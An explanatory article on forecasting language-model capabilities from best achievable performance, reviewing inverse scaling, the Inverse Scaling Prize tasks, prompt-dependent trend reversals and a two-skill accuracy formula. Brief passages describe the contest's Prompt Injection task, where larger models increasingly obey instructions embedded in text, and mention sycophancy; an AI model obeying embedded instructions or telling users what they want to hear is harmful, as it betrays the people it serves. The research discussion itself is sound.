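# Forecasting AI capabilities from best achievable performance instead of fixed-prompt scores

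## What does a scaling forecast assume about the prompt?

A scaling forecast predicts how well a future AI model will do at a task by extending the results of existing models. Most of these forecasts concern large language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People use them to answer questions, write software or operate a computer. The forecaster picks a test, collects the scores of a series of models ordered by size or age, fits a curve through them, and reads off the value for a model nobody has trained yet. AI developers use this method to plan training budgets, and safety researchers use it to estimate when a model might first be able to do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network without human help.

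Each score in the series depends on both the model and how the tester presents the task. The *prompt* is the text the model receives. The tester can word it in different ways, include solved examples, let the model write out its working or use tools, and allow one attempt or a hundred. *Elicitation* is anything people do to get a model to show what it can do, including these choices and extra training. A forecast that extrapolates the scores assumes these choices will stay the same. The choices hardly matter on some tasks, but on others they move one model's score from under 20% to over 90%. On some tasks, scores fall with scale under one prompt and rise under another.

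### Scaling curves and trend signs

A *scaling curve* plots performance on a task against a measure of scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plots training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model, on the horizontal axis. Training compute grows with the amount of training text and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. Training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), so the axis is normally logarithmic, which means that each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor.

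Compute is an imperfect measure of scale. Wei and colleagues note that the models Gopher and Chinchilla used similar compute, although Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) warns that comparing different model families by compute can mislead, because each family has its own ratio of size to data. Most developers of leading models also no longer publish their compute, so *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) puts release date on the horizontal axis for its main forecasts. The vertical axis can vary too. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures an agent's performance by how long a human expert takes on tasks where the agent's predicted success rate is one half.

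The *trend sign* of a scaling curve is its direction. A positive curve rises, a flat one stays level, an inverse one falls, and a U-shaped one falls and then rises. McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, that found eleven tasks with inverse curves. They also describe inverted-U curves, which rise and then fall. A sign holds only for the tested range of scale. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 models score close to zero on a benchmark of short arithmetic problems across several orders of magnitude of compute, then jump at about 2 × 10^22 operations, so a forecaster with data only up to 10^22 would have drawn a flat curve.

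### One question asked four ways

In one problem from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The task is to find how many metres he runs in a week, which is 540.

A *zero-shot* prompt gives the model the question, perhaps with an instruction, but no solved examples. A *few-shot* prompt adds some solved examples, and a *1-shot* prompt adds one. The terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3 and typically used ten to a hundred examples in a few-shot prompt. These prompts leave the model's parameters unchanged, whereas *fine-tuning* adjusts them, typically with thousands of examples.

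Under plain zero-shot or few-shot prompting, a model of that period had to produce "540" straight away. *Chain-of-thought* prompting has it write the intermediate steps first (nine sprints, nine times sixty). The tester can elicit these steps with solved examples that include their working, or with less effort by adding a short instruction. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then fed the question and working back to it with a cue for the final number.

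A *scaffold* is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries or several steps. For the sprint problem, the model might write a one-line program, the scaffold would run it and return the output, and the model would submit 540. A model can solve a problem this simple without a scaffold, but it needs one to repair a large piece of software. The scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues built has a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and it stops after 50 messages or two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

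Kojima and colleagues ran the first three kinds of prompt on one model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002. MultiArith is another set of arithmetic word problems.

| Prompt | MultiArith, % correct | GSM8K, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Question plus "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with working | 93.0 | 48.7 |

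Repeating the comparison across model sizes showed that accuracy stayed mostly flat as models got larger if they answered without written working. Written working made accuracy climb steeply with size, although it didn't help the smallest models.

These figures are out of date. Chat models now commonly write out their steps without being asked, and developers train the reasoning models that arrived in 2024 to do so at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures of capability sped up around the time those models came out. For forecasters, this means that the method a model uses can change while the wording of the prompt stays the same, because a bare question now gets models to do much of the work that a tester in 2022 had to ask for.

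Scores also depend on the scoring method. When the prompt contained only the question, Kojima and colleagues took the first number in the reply, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, initially took the last number. Under that rule, a correct reply of 160 minutes followed by "2 hours and 40 minutes" in brackets would be read as 40 and marked wrong. The rule misread about 15% of replies in a ten-problem pilot. Multiple-choice questions can be scored without a written reply. McKenzie and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the listed options and scored it on how much went to the correct one.

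When a model works through a scaffold, a program usually checks the result. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real open-source software, runs tests on the repaired code. Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a repair is useful. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing repairs by recent agents.

### Fixed-prompt and frontier forecasts

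A(C, e) is the score of a model of scale C under elicitation method e, which includes the prompt, the answer format, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring. Each column of the table above lists four values of A at a single C.

A *fixed-prompt curve* gives every model the same prompt, answer format and scoring. A fixed-prompt forecast picks one method, e0, and extends A(C, e0) to larger or later models. A frontier forecast extends a different quantity:

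F(C) = max over e in E of A(C, e)

Here E is a stated set of methods within a stated budget, and F is the *elicitation frontier*, the best performance any method in E can achieve at each scale. The *elicitation gap* is F(C) − A(C, e0). If E consists of the four prompts in the table and e0 is the bare question, F on MultiArith is 93.0 and the gap is 75.3 points.

The forecaster takes the maximum at each scale, so the best method can change along the curve, and often does. In results collected by Wei and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary few-shot prompting only from about 10^23 operations upward. Fine-tuning on instructions hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped at around 100 billion. Khan reports a reversal at the upper end, comparing a prompt with strict rules against using outside knowledge to plain step-by-step prompting. On GPT-4o, the strict prompt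 got 97 of 100 problems right and the plain one 93. On GPT-5, over 1,317 problems, the strict prompt scored 94.0% and the plain one 96.4%. Khan ran each problem once, and the GPT-4o gap is only four problems, so this is only weak evidence.

The clearest example is *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, which compared two ways of posing multiple-choice questions. One lists the options under letters and has the model pick a letter. The other leaves out the list, and the tester checks which option the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest of the 15 models tested scored near chance with the lettered format but above chance with the other. Llama 3 70B, the strongest, scored 93.7% with the lettered format and 69.0% with the other. The OLMES standard runs both formats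 and keeps the higher score, so it is a small elicitation frontier with two methods in E.

F is never below A(C, e0) as long as E contains e0, because the score under e0 is then one of the candidates for the maximum. This holds for the scores themselves at every scale, but two curves fitted separately and extrapolated may cross. If they do, at least one of the fits is wrong.

The definition allows F to fall as scale increases. This happens whenever every method in E does worse at the larger scale than the best method did at the smaller one. Adding a method to E can never lower F at any scale, but it can make the curve less steep. In the science questions, for example, allowing the second format raises the weak models' scores and leaves the strong models' scores unchanged. Whether frontiers rise in practice has to be measured. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals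 the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked at several thousand models and found that raw models, straight from their main training run, quite often scored lower than others built with less compute. The upper edge of the scores rose much more consistently among models with *post-training*, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The curve they fitted to that edge cannot fall by construction, so its shape alone is not evidence that the frontier rises.

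F also depends on E, particularly the token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, from one million tokens per attempt to ten million. Scores rose by an average of 11.7 points across six models, though the spread was wide and there were only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, raising the budget from 16 million tokens to 30 million added 0.3 points.

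They also varied the feedback the model received. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, repeated submissions raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points when the model learned after each try whether it was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. An attacker who can see whether a break-in has worked gets that kind of feedback, but a patient asking about a symptom does not. "The best achievable performance" therefore has no definite value until someone specifies what is in E.

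### Capability and default behaviour

F is meant to measure *capability*, which is what a model can do when someone tries to get the best from it, rather than *default behaviour*, which is what it does under ordinary use. Kojima and colleagues tried several prompts on MultiArith. The model scored 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", although its results with other prompts showed that it could do the sums.

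Linguists and psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes it from Noam Chomsky, who made it in 1965. A child who understands that other people can hold mistaken beliefs may fail a test of that understanding because the wording of the question confused her. A correct answer can also mislead, since it may be luck, and taking the best result over many methods makes lucky answers more likely to count.

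Default behaviour also includes tendencies that have little to do with skill. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls these propensities, gives sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as an example, and argues that existing tests often fail to distinguish them from capability. For instance, a model that misses a user's mistake gets the same score as one that notices the mistake but goes along with it.

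A fixed-prompt curve, A(C, e0), describes default behaviour only if the prompt e0 resembles what users do. Benchmark prompts are often nothing like ordinary use. Gu and colleagues, for example, put five hand-picked solved examples in front of every question, which hardly any user would do. A curve measured that way describes performance under one convention, which may still be useful for comparing models.

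### What is at stake in the choice of curve

A forecast can depend heavily on which scores it extends. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for SWE-bench Verified based on scores from their own simple scaffold and on the best published scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. Extending the simple-scaffold scores gave a forecast of 54% for January 2026, while including the best published scores gave 87%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the forecasts were closer, at 55% and 66%, probably because far fewer people had tried to get good results on it. The higher forecast follows the actual public record, but almost every score in that record comes from a different scaffold, so part of the increase may come from better scaffolds rather than better models.

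A flat or falling curve does not show whether a model needs more scale or a different prompt. With a 1-shot prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at its largest size. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. But PaLM, a later Google model of the same general design, beat chance once it reached about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. That task needed more scale, while MultiArith needed only a few more words in the prompt. This uncertainty matters most for an *inability claim*, the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous however anyone asks it. Such a claim is about F, for a set E as wide as the methods open to a determined attacker, and a low A(C, e0) does not put an upper limit on F.

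## Can a change of prompt turn a falling curve into a rising one?

It can on some tasks. The best-known cases come from tasks that researchers collected in 2022 because larger models did worse on them than smaller ones. Within months, a group at Google reported that on most of these tasks a still larger model improved again with the prompt unchanged, which made the curve U-shaped. The group also found that on several of the tasks, changing the prompt made the same models' scores rise with size.

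### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The tasks came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran from June to October 2022. Entrants had to submit at least 300 test questions, a plot showing that larger GPT-3 models scored lower on them, and an argument that this failure mattered. The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds, and eleven won third prizes. The organisers awarded no second or grand prizes because they thought no entry had shown convincingly that its failure would cause harm in practice.

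An entrant with access to GPT-3 could have found a task that exploited a quirk specific to GPT-3. To catch this, the organisers also ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. The models in the contest covered more than five orders of magnitude of training compute, from about 10^18 to 10^23 operations. On most of the winning tasks, scores fell as models got larger in the majority of the model series. The organisers also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, and on every winning task their answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time, so the questions were not simply confusing or wrong.

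One winner, Negation QA, inserts "not" after "is" in an existing set of multiple-choice questions. A typical question is "A beagle is not a type of _____?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". The smallest models guessed and scored around 50%. Beyond roughly 10^22 operations, many of the series dropped below chance because the models increasingly chose "dog", apparently answering as if the "not" were missing.

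Another winner, Redefine Math, gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. One prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The correct answer is 4, but a model that uses the usual value of π answers 3. In every model series that McKenzie and colleagues tested, the largest model did worse on this task than the smallest.

The contest rewarded falling curves, so the winning tasks are a poor guide to how often curves fall. Falling curves may also recover less often in general than they did among these tasks, because a search for tasks on which the best models of 2022 did badly will pick up some on which those models happened to be near the lowest point of the curve.

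### The exchange of November 2022

The first round had two winners besides Negation QA and Redefine Math. Quote Repetition asks the model to repeat a famous quotation with a word changed. Hindsight Neglect asks whether someone was right to take a bet, and its prompt contains ten solved examples in which every good bet happened to win and every bad bet happened to lose. The final question breaks this pattern, so a model that has learned to judge bets by their outcome gets it wrong.

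Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on these four tasks in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters (540B), and Google trained it with about five times the compute of any model in the contest. The paper's first version, from November 2022, reported that performance recovered at 540B on three of the four tasks.

Ethan Perez, one of the contest's organisers, objected that these were no longer the same tasks. For some of them, the Google group had added a solved example to a prompt that had none, which Perez thought was probably a very large hint. For another, the group had cut the number of solved examples, even though larger models failed that task because of misleading examples. The new scores on PaLM were therefore not comparable with the old scores on other models, and the apparent recovery could have come from the prompts.

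The second version, dated 14 November, used the contest's exact prompts and scoring. It reported a recovery on two tasks instead of three. Perez accepted the new setup but still found the result somewhat surprising, because the curves had fallen so consistently in the other model series.

The count of two was wrong because the 62B model's scores on Negation QA and Hindsight Neglect had been swapped, an error Wei discovered while preparing the third version. After the correction, three of the four curves were U-shaped under the original prompts. Perez was still right to criticize the method, because the first comparison could not separate the effect of scale from the effect of the prompt, even though the corrected comparison gave the same count as the first.

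The second version also kept the altered prompts, but presented them as a separate experiment. It found that none of the four curves was inverse when the models wrote out their reasoning. It therefore called the phrase "inverse scaling task" under-specified, because a task can have a falling curve with one prompt and a rising curve with another. The paper also describes scores without chain-of-thought as only a lower bound on what a model can do. Some people discussing the paper suspected that models of the time already understood negation fairly well and that Negation QA failed to show this. Others expected larger models to solve the task without a change of prompt.

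### All eleven tasks

Later versions covered all eleven winners. With the original prompts, PaLM's curve was U-shaped on six tasks, falling on four and rising on one. The published version, *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, 2023), has the same counts.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, including Negation QA, the largest PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. Classifying borderline curves also takes judgement. On the Into the Unknown task, PaLM's score rose from 36.0% at 62B to 36.7% at 540B, but Wei and colleagues still classed the curve as inverse.

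They then added a single solved example to each prompt. The table lists the scores on four tasks at 1B, 8B, 62B and 540B.

| Task | Original prompt, % correct | One example added, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1 | 2.7, 1.4, 7.1, 24.4 |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4, 49.6, 36.0, 36.7 | 49.3, 50.8, 24.3, 47.9 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6, 33.5, 31.0, 40.2 | 55.9, 38.3, 44.1, 57.8 |
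| Modus Tollens | 100.0, 0.0, 57.7, 76.0 | 100.0, 0.0, 12.6, 50.5 |

Pattern Match Suppression tests whether a model can continue an alternating series of letters but break the pattern at the end. Into the Unknown tests whether it can pick which of two facts would help answer a question, when one only repeats information already in the prompt. Adding an example to the prompt turned the inverse curve into a U-shaped one on both tasks. Even with the example, the 540B model scored 24.4% on the first task and 47.9% on the second, both below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

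Memo Trap asks for a well-known phrase with a different ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow" followed by "heavy". Here the example raised the 540B model's score from below chance to above it. Modus Tollens presents a short argument (if John has a pet, John has a dog; John has no dog; so John has no pet) and asks whether the conclusion is correct. On this task, the example lowered the 540B model's score from 76.0% to 50.5%. The 1B model's perfect score is not evidence of logical skill, because the right answer to every question in this set is "yes".

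With one example in the prompt, ten of the eleven curves were no longer inverse. The exception was Redefine, but Wei and colleagues later learned that the contest had released faulty data for that task. On the corrected data, its curve became U-shaped as well.

McKenzie and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models from Anthropic and DeepMind, with up to 72 examples in the prompt. More examples improved the trend on most tasks, although some curves kept falling. On Sig Figs, which asks the model to round a number to a given number of significant figures, examples made all of their models worse, but PaLM 540B improved from 59.9% to 74.2% with one example. On Modus Tollens, examples improved the trend for the Anthropic and DeepMind models but hurt PaLM. A forecaster can't assume that a prompt that improves the curve for one family of models will do the same for another.

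Chain-of-thought had a larger effect on the four first-round tasks. The curves for Negation QA, Hindsight Neglect and Redefine Math all rose with model size. Quote Repetition stayed U-shaped, but the 540B model got everything right. Scores changed greatly on some of Redefine Math's eight sub-tasks. On one that replaces the plus sign with a random digit, the models scored 61%, 69%, 55% and 33% in order of size without written reasoning. With it, the 8B, 62B and 540B models all scored 100%. On another sub-task, the 540B model went from 10% to 100%. The eighth sub-task requires calculating remainders such as 876 mod 23, and even the largest model did no better than chance on it with written reasoning.

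A later version of the paper tested chain-of-thought on some second-round tasks, where it was less reliable. In Repetitive Algebra, the model must solve a simple equation after a run of examples that mostly share one answer. PaLM 540B scored 90.6% with the original prompt and 64.5% with chain-of-thought and an extra example. The curve rose under both prompts, but a tester who used only chain-of-thought, supposedly the stronger method, would have underestimated the model by 26 points.

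### What a forecaster would have predicted from the 62B model

The second version of the paper gives scores for the first-round tasks in three formats: the contest's original prompt, a rewritten prompt, and the rewritten prompt with chain-of-thought. The rewritten prompt lists the answer options, includes at least one solved example and asks the model to finish with "the answer is". The highest of the three scores at each model size form a small elicitation frontier.

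Suppose a forecaster in 2022 had results for the 1B, 8B and 62B models and wanted to predict the 540B model's score. Google used about eight times as much compute for the 62B model as for the 8B model, and about nine times as much for the 540B model as for the 62B model, so the two steps are nearly equal on a logarithmic axis. A simple forecast assumes that the score will keep changing at the same rate as between 8B and 62B, up to a maximum of 100. The table shows the results of this rule, with the Negation QA score at 62B corrected.

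| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | Forecast for 540B | Actual score at 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine Math, original prompt | 82 | 79 | 69 | 58 | 48 |
| Redefine Math, best of three | 82 | 85 | 94 | 100 | 94 |
| Negation QA, original prompt | 43 | 46 | 29 | 11 | 40 |
| Negation QA, best of three | 54 | 54 | 68 | 83 | 85 |
| Quote Repetition, best of three | 97 | 97 | 92 | 87 | 100 |

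Scores on Redefine Math under the original prompt suggest that the task gets harder as models grow, and extrapolating them gives 58% at 540B. Extrapolating the best-case curve suggests that the 540B model will have almost no trouble. Both forecasts are roughly right about the direction of their own curve, since the score under the original prompt fell further, to 48%, while the best score stayed at 94%. The forecaster goes wrong only by using the original prompt to judge what the larger model could do, which underestimates its best score by 36 points. The best score probably stopped at 94% because seven of the eight sub-tasks were already at 100% by 62B, which left only the remainders to improve.

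The fixed-prompt forecast for Negation QA predicted a fixed-prompt score of 11%, but the model scored 40% because the curve turned upward at the last step. The best-case forecast of 83% was close to the actual 85%, but this was partly luck. A straight line fitted through all three sizes, instead of only the last two, would have given 67%. The best scores of 54% at 1B and 8B are also weak evidence that the models beat chance, since the task has two options and only 300 questions, and the best of several near-random scores is usually a little above 50%.

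The misplaced number shows how fragile these forecasts are. The second version of the paper gave the original-prompt score for Negation QA at 62B as 45 instead of 29. A forecaster who trusted that number would have drawn a nearly flat curve and predicted 44% for the 540B model, which is much closer to the actual score than the forecast from the correct data.

The best-case curve does not always rise. On Quote Repetition, a frontier forecast based on the three prompt formats tested gets the direction wrong. The best score fell from 97% at 8B to 92% at 62B, so the simple rule predicts a further fall to 87% at 540B, but the 540B model scored 100%. Trying more prompts might have removed the dip at 62B.

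### How much the new prompts gave away

The new formats changed several things at once, including the scoring. Under the original prompts, the tester takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer. In the new formats, the model writes a reply, and a program checks whether the final answer matches exactly. A difference between the two scores could therefore come from the change in scoring rather than from better reasoning. Comparing scores with and without chain-of-thought within the new format avoids this problem, because both are scored the same way.

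The solved examples also give the model information about the task. One negated question with its correct answer shows the model that the "not" matters. On Negation QA, the rewritten prompt changed the shape of the curve without any chain-of-thought, and Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples were responsible. Chain-of-thought prompts give the model more information, because their examples also show the reasoning.

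Whether this help should count depends on what the forecast is for. Someone trying to misuse a model can write an example, test it and try another, so a forecast of what that person could achieve has to include such help. An ordinary user asking a one-off question will rarely supply a solved example. Wei and colleagues say that the tasks with falling zero-shot curves deserve further study, because a bare question is one of the things users are most likely to type. Also, no one can write an example for a task that nobody yet knows how to do. Relatedly, McKenzie and colleagues call for methods that remove inverse scaling without spelling out how to perform the task.

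The evidence at the small end of the curve is thin. The Google group did not run chain-of-thought on the 1B model for the first-round tasks, so the best score at that size is the better of two formats. Chain-of-thought probably would not have raised it, because when the group later tried it at 1B on two other tasks, the model scored 0.8% and 1.8%, far below its results with the original prompts. Still, the rising chain-of-thought curves for the first-round tasks rest on only three models. The 1B model was also trained on 40 billion tokens of text, against 780 billion for each of the others, so the first step on the curve changes the amount of data as well as the size of the model.

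### Asking for shorter answers

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports cases in which larger models improved by writing less, whereas the 2022 experiments improved them by having them write more. Hakim tested 31 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. These are ordinary test questions, while the contest tasks had been designed or selected to make larger models fail.

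On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion. The average difference on those problems was 28.4 percentage points. Hakim suspected that the larger models were getting these problems wrong because they wrote too much, and tested this on seven models with three kinds of prompt. The control prompt set no limit on length. The brief prompt asked for a short answer, for example a solution of under 50 words to a mathematics problem. The direct prompt asked for only the answer.

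With the control prompt, the large models got 40.2% of the 115 problems right and the small ones 84.4%. The brief prompt raised the large models to 66.5% and lowered the small ones by 3.1 points. The large models scored 61.7% with the direct prompt, so they did best with some written working, but less than they wrote with the control prompt.

The effect varied a good deal between benchmarks. In the table, a positive gap means that the small models did better.

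| Benchmark | Inverse problems found | Gap with control prompt, points | Gap with brief prompt, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |

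Asking for brief answers reversed the order on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, putting the large models ahead. It did not help on BoolQ, which had the most inverse problems of the five. Hakim attributes this to BoolQ questions requiring the model to connect several sentences of a passage, which short answers interfere with. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

The evidence is too weak to support Hakim's conclusion that the reversals prove large models have superior abilities which standard prompts hide. The two reversals were measured on 13 and 11 problems, and on 13 problems a lead of 7.7 points is one more correct answer.

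The choice of problems is a more serious weakness. Hakim picked the 115 because the large models had lost on them under the standard prompt. If a model's success on a problem depends partly on accidents of wording, this selects problems on which the large models did badly by chance, and a new prompt would not repeat the same bad luck. Large models did better on 715 of the 1,485 problems, more than six times as many as the small models did, so a change of wording could shrink or reverse the gap even if brevity had nothing to do with it. Hakim tested the brief prompt only on the selected problems. Running it on all 1,485 would help to settle this, as would rewording the prompt for the 115 without asking for brevity.

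There is some evidence that luck is not the whole explanation. The same selection picks problems on which the small models were lucky, so their scores should have fallen when the prompt changed, but they fell by only 3.1 points. However, the brief prompt did more than ask for short answers. For three of the benchmarks, the control prompt was just the question and the word "Answer", while the brief prompt also told the model that the question was multiple-choice and that it should reply with a letter. The scoring program marked a reply as wrong if it could not find a clear answer, so part of the improvement may come from replies that were easier to read. The large models in this experiment were also unusually prone to the problem, so Hakim treats the overall two-thirds reduction in the gap as an upper bound.

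The study fits the 2022 results in that a single instruction had very different effects on small and large models, so the comparison between them depended on which instruction the tester chose. The study is much weaker evidence that a whole benchmark's scaling curve would change direction, because the larger models were ahead more often anyway on the full set of problems.

### What later models did on these tasks

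PaLM is now a very old model, and the 2022 curves are mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, already did well on several tasks. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. McKenzie and colleagues obtained GPT-4 results on five other prize-winning tasks. The model was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, did well on Into the Unknown, and had mixed results on Pattern Match Suppression. On Memo Trap it scored below chance and worse than every GPT-3 model, so a large advance in general ability had not fixed that failure.

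With reasoning models, researchers can vary the amount of reasoning instead of adding it by hand. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) did this with Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the Prize tasks. Accuracy mostly stayed level or rose as the models reasoned for longer, and all three models improved on the task based on Quote Repetition. However, the experiment varied reasoning length rather than model size, so it does not show whether larger models do better than smaller ones.

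Models still often give the same answer when a question is negated. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gave open and commercial models pairs of questions that differed only in a negation, and the answer changed in just 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. Many models in the 2022 contest made much the same mistake when they chose "dog" to complete "A beagle is not a type of _____?".

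## Why does the direction of the trend depend on the prompt?

The usual explanation is that some tasks need two skills, which models acquire at different scales. A model with only one of them may give a confident wrong answer where a weaker model would have guessed, so scores can fall as models improve. A prompt that helps with the missing skill can prevent this drop. Researchers have tested this explanation fairly closely on questions that contain a negation, but hardly at all on other tasks.

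### Distractor tasks

McKenzie and colleagues trace some of the falling curves in their contest to a *distractor task*, an easier task that resembles the intended one. In the beagle question from Negation QA, the distractor is to name what a beagle is. They describe three stages:

1. Small models can do neither task, so they guess.
2. Larger models can do the distractor task but not the intended one, so they do worse than guessing.
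3. Still larger models may manage the intended task, and the score rises again.

The direction of the trend depends on which stages the tested models cover. If even the largest model is still doing the distractor task, the curve falls. If only the larger models have got past it, the curve is U-shaped. If even the smallest model has got past it, the curve only rises.

Sig Figs is another example. One question is to round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, with 94000 and 93786.33 as the options. A model that rounds to two decimal places instead will pick 93786.33. McKenzie and colleagues compare this to a human bias called attribute substitution, in which people answer an easy question in place of a hard one without noticing.

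McKenzie and colleagues use distractor tasks to explain only four of the eleven prize-winning tasks. They attribute the Memo Trap result, for example, to models following memorised text instead of the instructions. Wei and colleagues suggest a distractor for all eleven, which for Memo Trap is repeating the famous quotation. Which explanation is right affects what a forecaster should expect. A model may eventually become good enough to do the harder task instead of the distractor, but McKenzie and colleagues find it less clear that scale will reduce the influence of memorised text, since training makes models better at reproducing it.

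Wei and colleagues call their account speculative and did not test it. They add that measuring the distractor task alone would be an imperfect test, because the two tasks may affect each other.

Even if the account is right, more scale doesn't always help. In the contest's Prompt Injection task, the model has to repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying an instruction inside it. The smallest models couldn't copy the sentence. Models trained with about 10^21 operations could, but performance got worse above that, apparently because larger models began to follow the instruction. Here the distractor takes more ability than the intended task, so the curve rises and then falls.

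### The NeQA study

The best evidence comes from Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*. Two of them had entered Negation QA in the contest, and the group expanded it into NeQA, which has 1,718 negated questions with two options each. They tested four model families with three main prompts. The plain prompt gives only the question and the options. The hint prompt adds an instruction to choose the wrong answer to the original question if the question contains a negation. The chain-of-thought prompt contains solved examples that first answer the question without its negation and then switch to the other option. They also tried solved examples without the reasoning.

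The table gives the results for GPT-3.

| Prompt | 0.35B, % correct | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54 | 54 | 36 | 33 |
| Examples, answers only | 51 | 55 | 51 | 22 |
| Hint | 55 | 47 | 35 | 51 |
| Examples with reasoning | 48 | 48 | 53 | 65 |

The same models on the same questions produce a falling curve with the plain prompt, a U-shaped one with the hint and a rising one with chain-of-thought. The pattern is less clear in the other families. Zhang and colleagues class the chain-of-thought curve as positive in all four families, but the three Jurassic models scored 49%, 53% and 51%, which is effectively flat on a test of only 100 questions. In the family of GPT-3 models with further training, the plain prompt gave a U-shaped curve, but the rise from 31% to 56% to 71% came from three versions of the largest model that OpenAI had trained in different ways, so it may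 have little to do with size.

The 100 questions come from parts of NeQA where models clearly improved with size on the original, un-negated questions, so the curves are steeper than they would be for negated questions in general. In two of the excluded parts, GPT-3 neither improved much on the original questions nor got much worse on the negated ones. The distractor account predicts this, since a model that isn't getting better at the distractor task should not get worse at the intended one.

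Zhang and colleagues then measured the two skills separately. GPT-3's accuracy on the original questions rose fairly steadily with model size, from 44% to 47%, 61% and 76%. To measure understanding of negation, they showed the models a sentence and its negated version and asked whether the two were the same or different. Accuracy on this task improved suddenly. In the further-trained family, it stayed around 50% up to the first version of the largest model, then jumped to 95% in the next version.

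A stronger prompt brought this transition forward. The first version of the largest further-trained model rose from 51% to 94%, and the largest original GPT-3 from 53% to 83%. The stronger prompt only added a statement that negated sentences differ from the originals, which nearly gives away the answer, so the gains are weak evidence that the models had become better at handling negation.

### A formula with two skills

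A simple formula shows how two improving skills can produce a falling score. Let q be the chance that the model answers the plain question correctly, and u the chance that it registers the negation. Assume that these are independent and that there are two options. A model that registers the negation is right whenever it knows the plain answer. A model that misses the negation is right only when it would have got the plain question wrong. Its accuracy is therefore

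A = uq + (1 − u)(1 − q)

If q′ and u′ are the rates at which the two skills improve with scale, accuracy changes at the rate

A′ = (2u − 1)q′ + (2q − 1)u′

While u is below one half, the first term is negative, so better knowledge lowers the score. The second term is positive as long as the model does better than chance on plain questions. The score starts to rise once the second term outweighs the first. This can happen before u reaches one half, but the score stays below 50% until then.

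The next table works this out for four model sizes with invented values. Knowledge is the same under both prompts, and only u differs.

| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q, knows the plain answer | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| u, weak prompt | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Accuracy, weak prompt** | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| u, strong prompt | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
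| **Accuracy, strong prompt** | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

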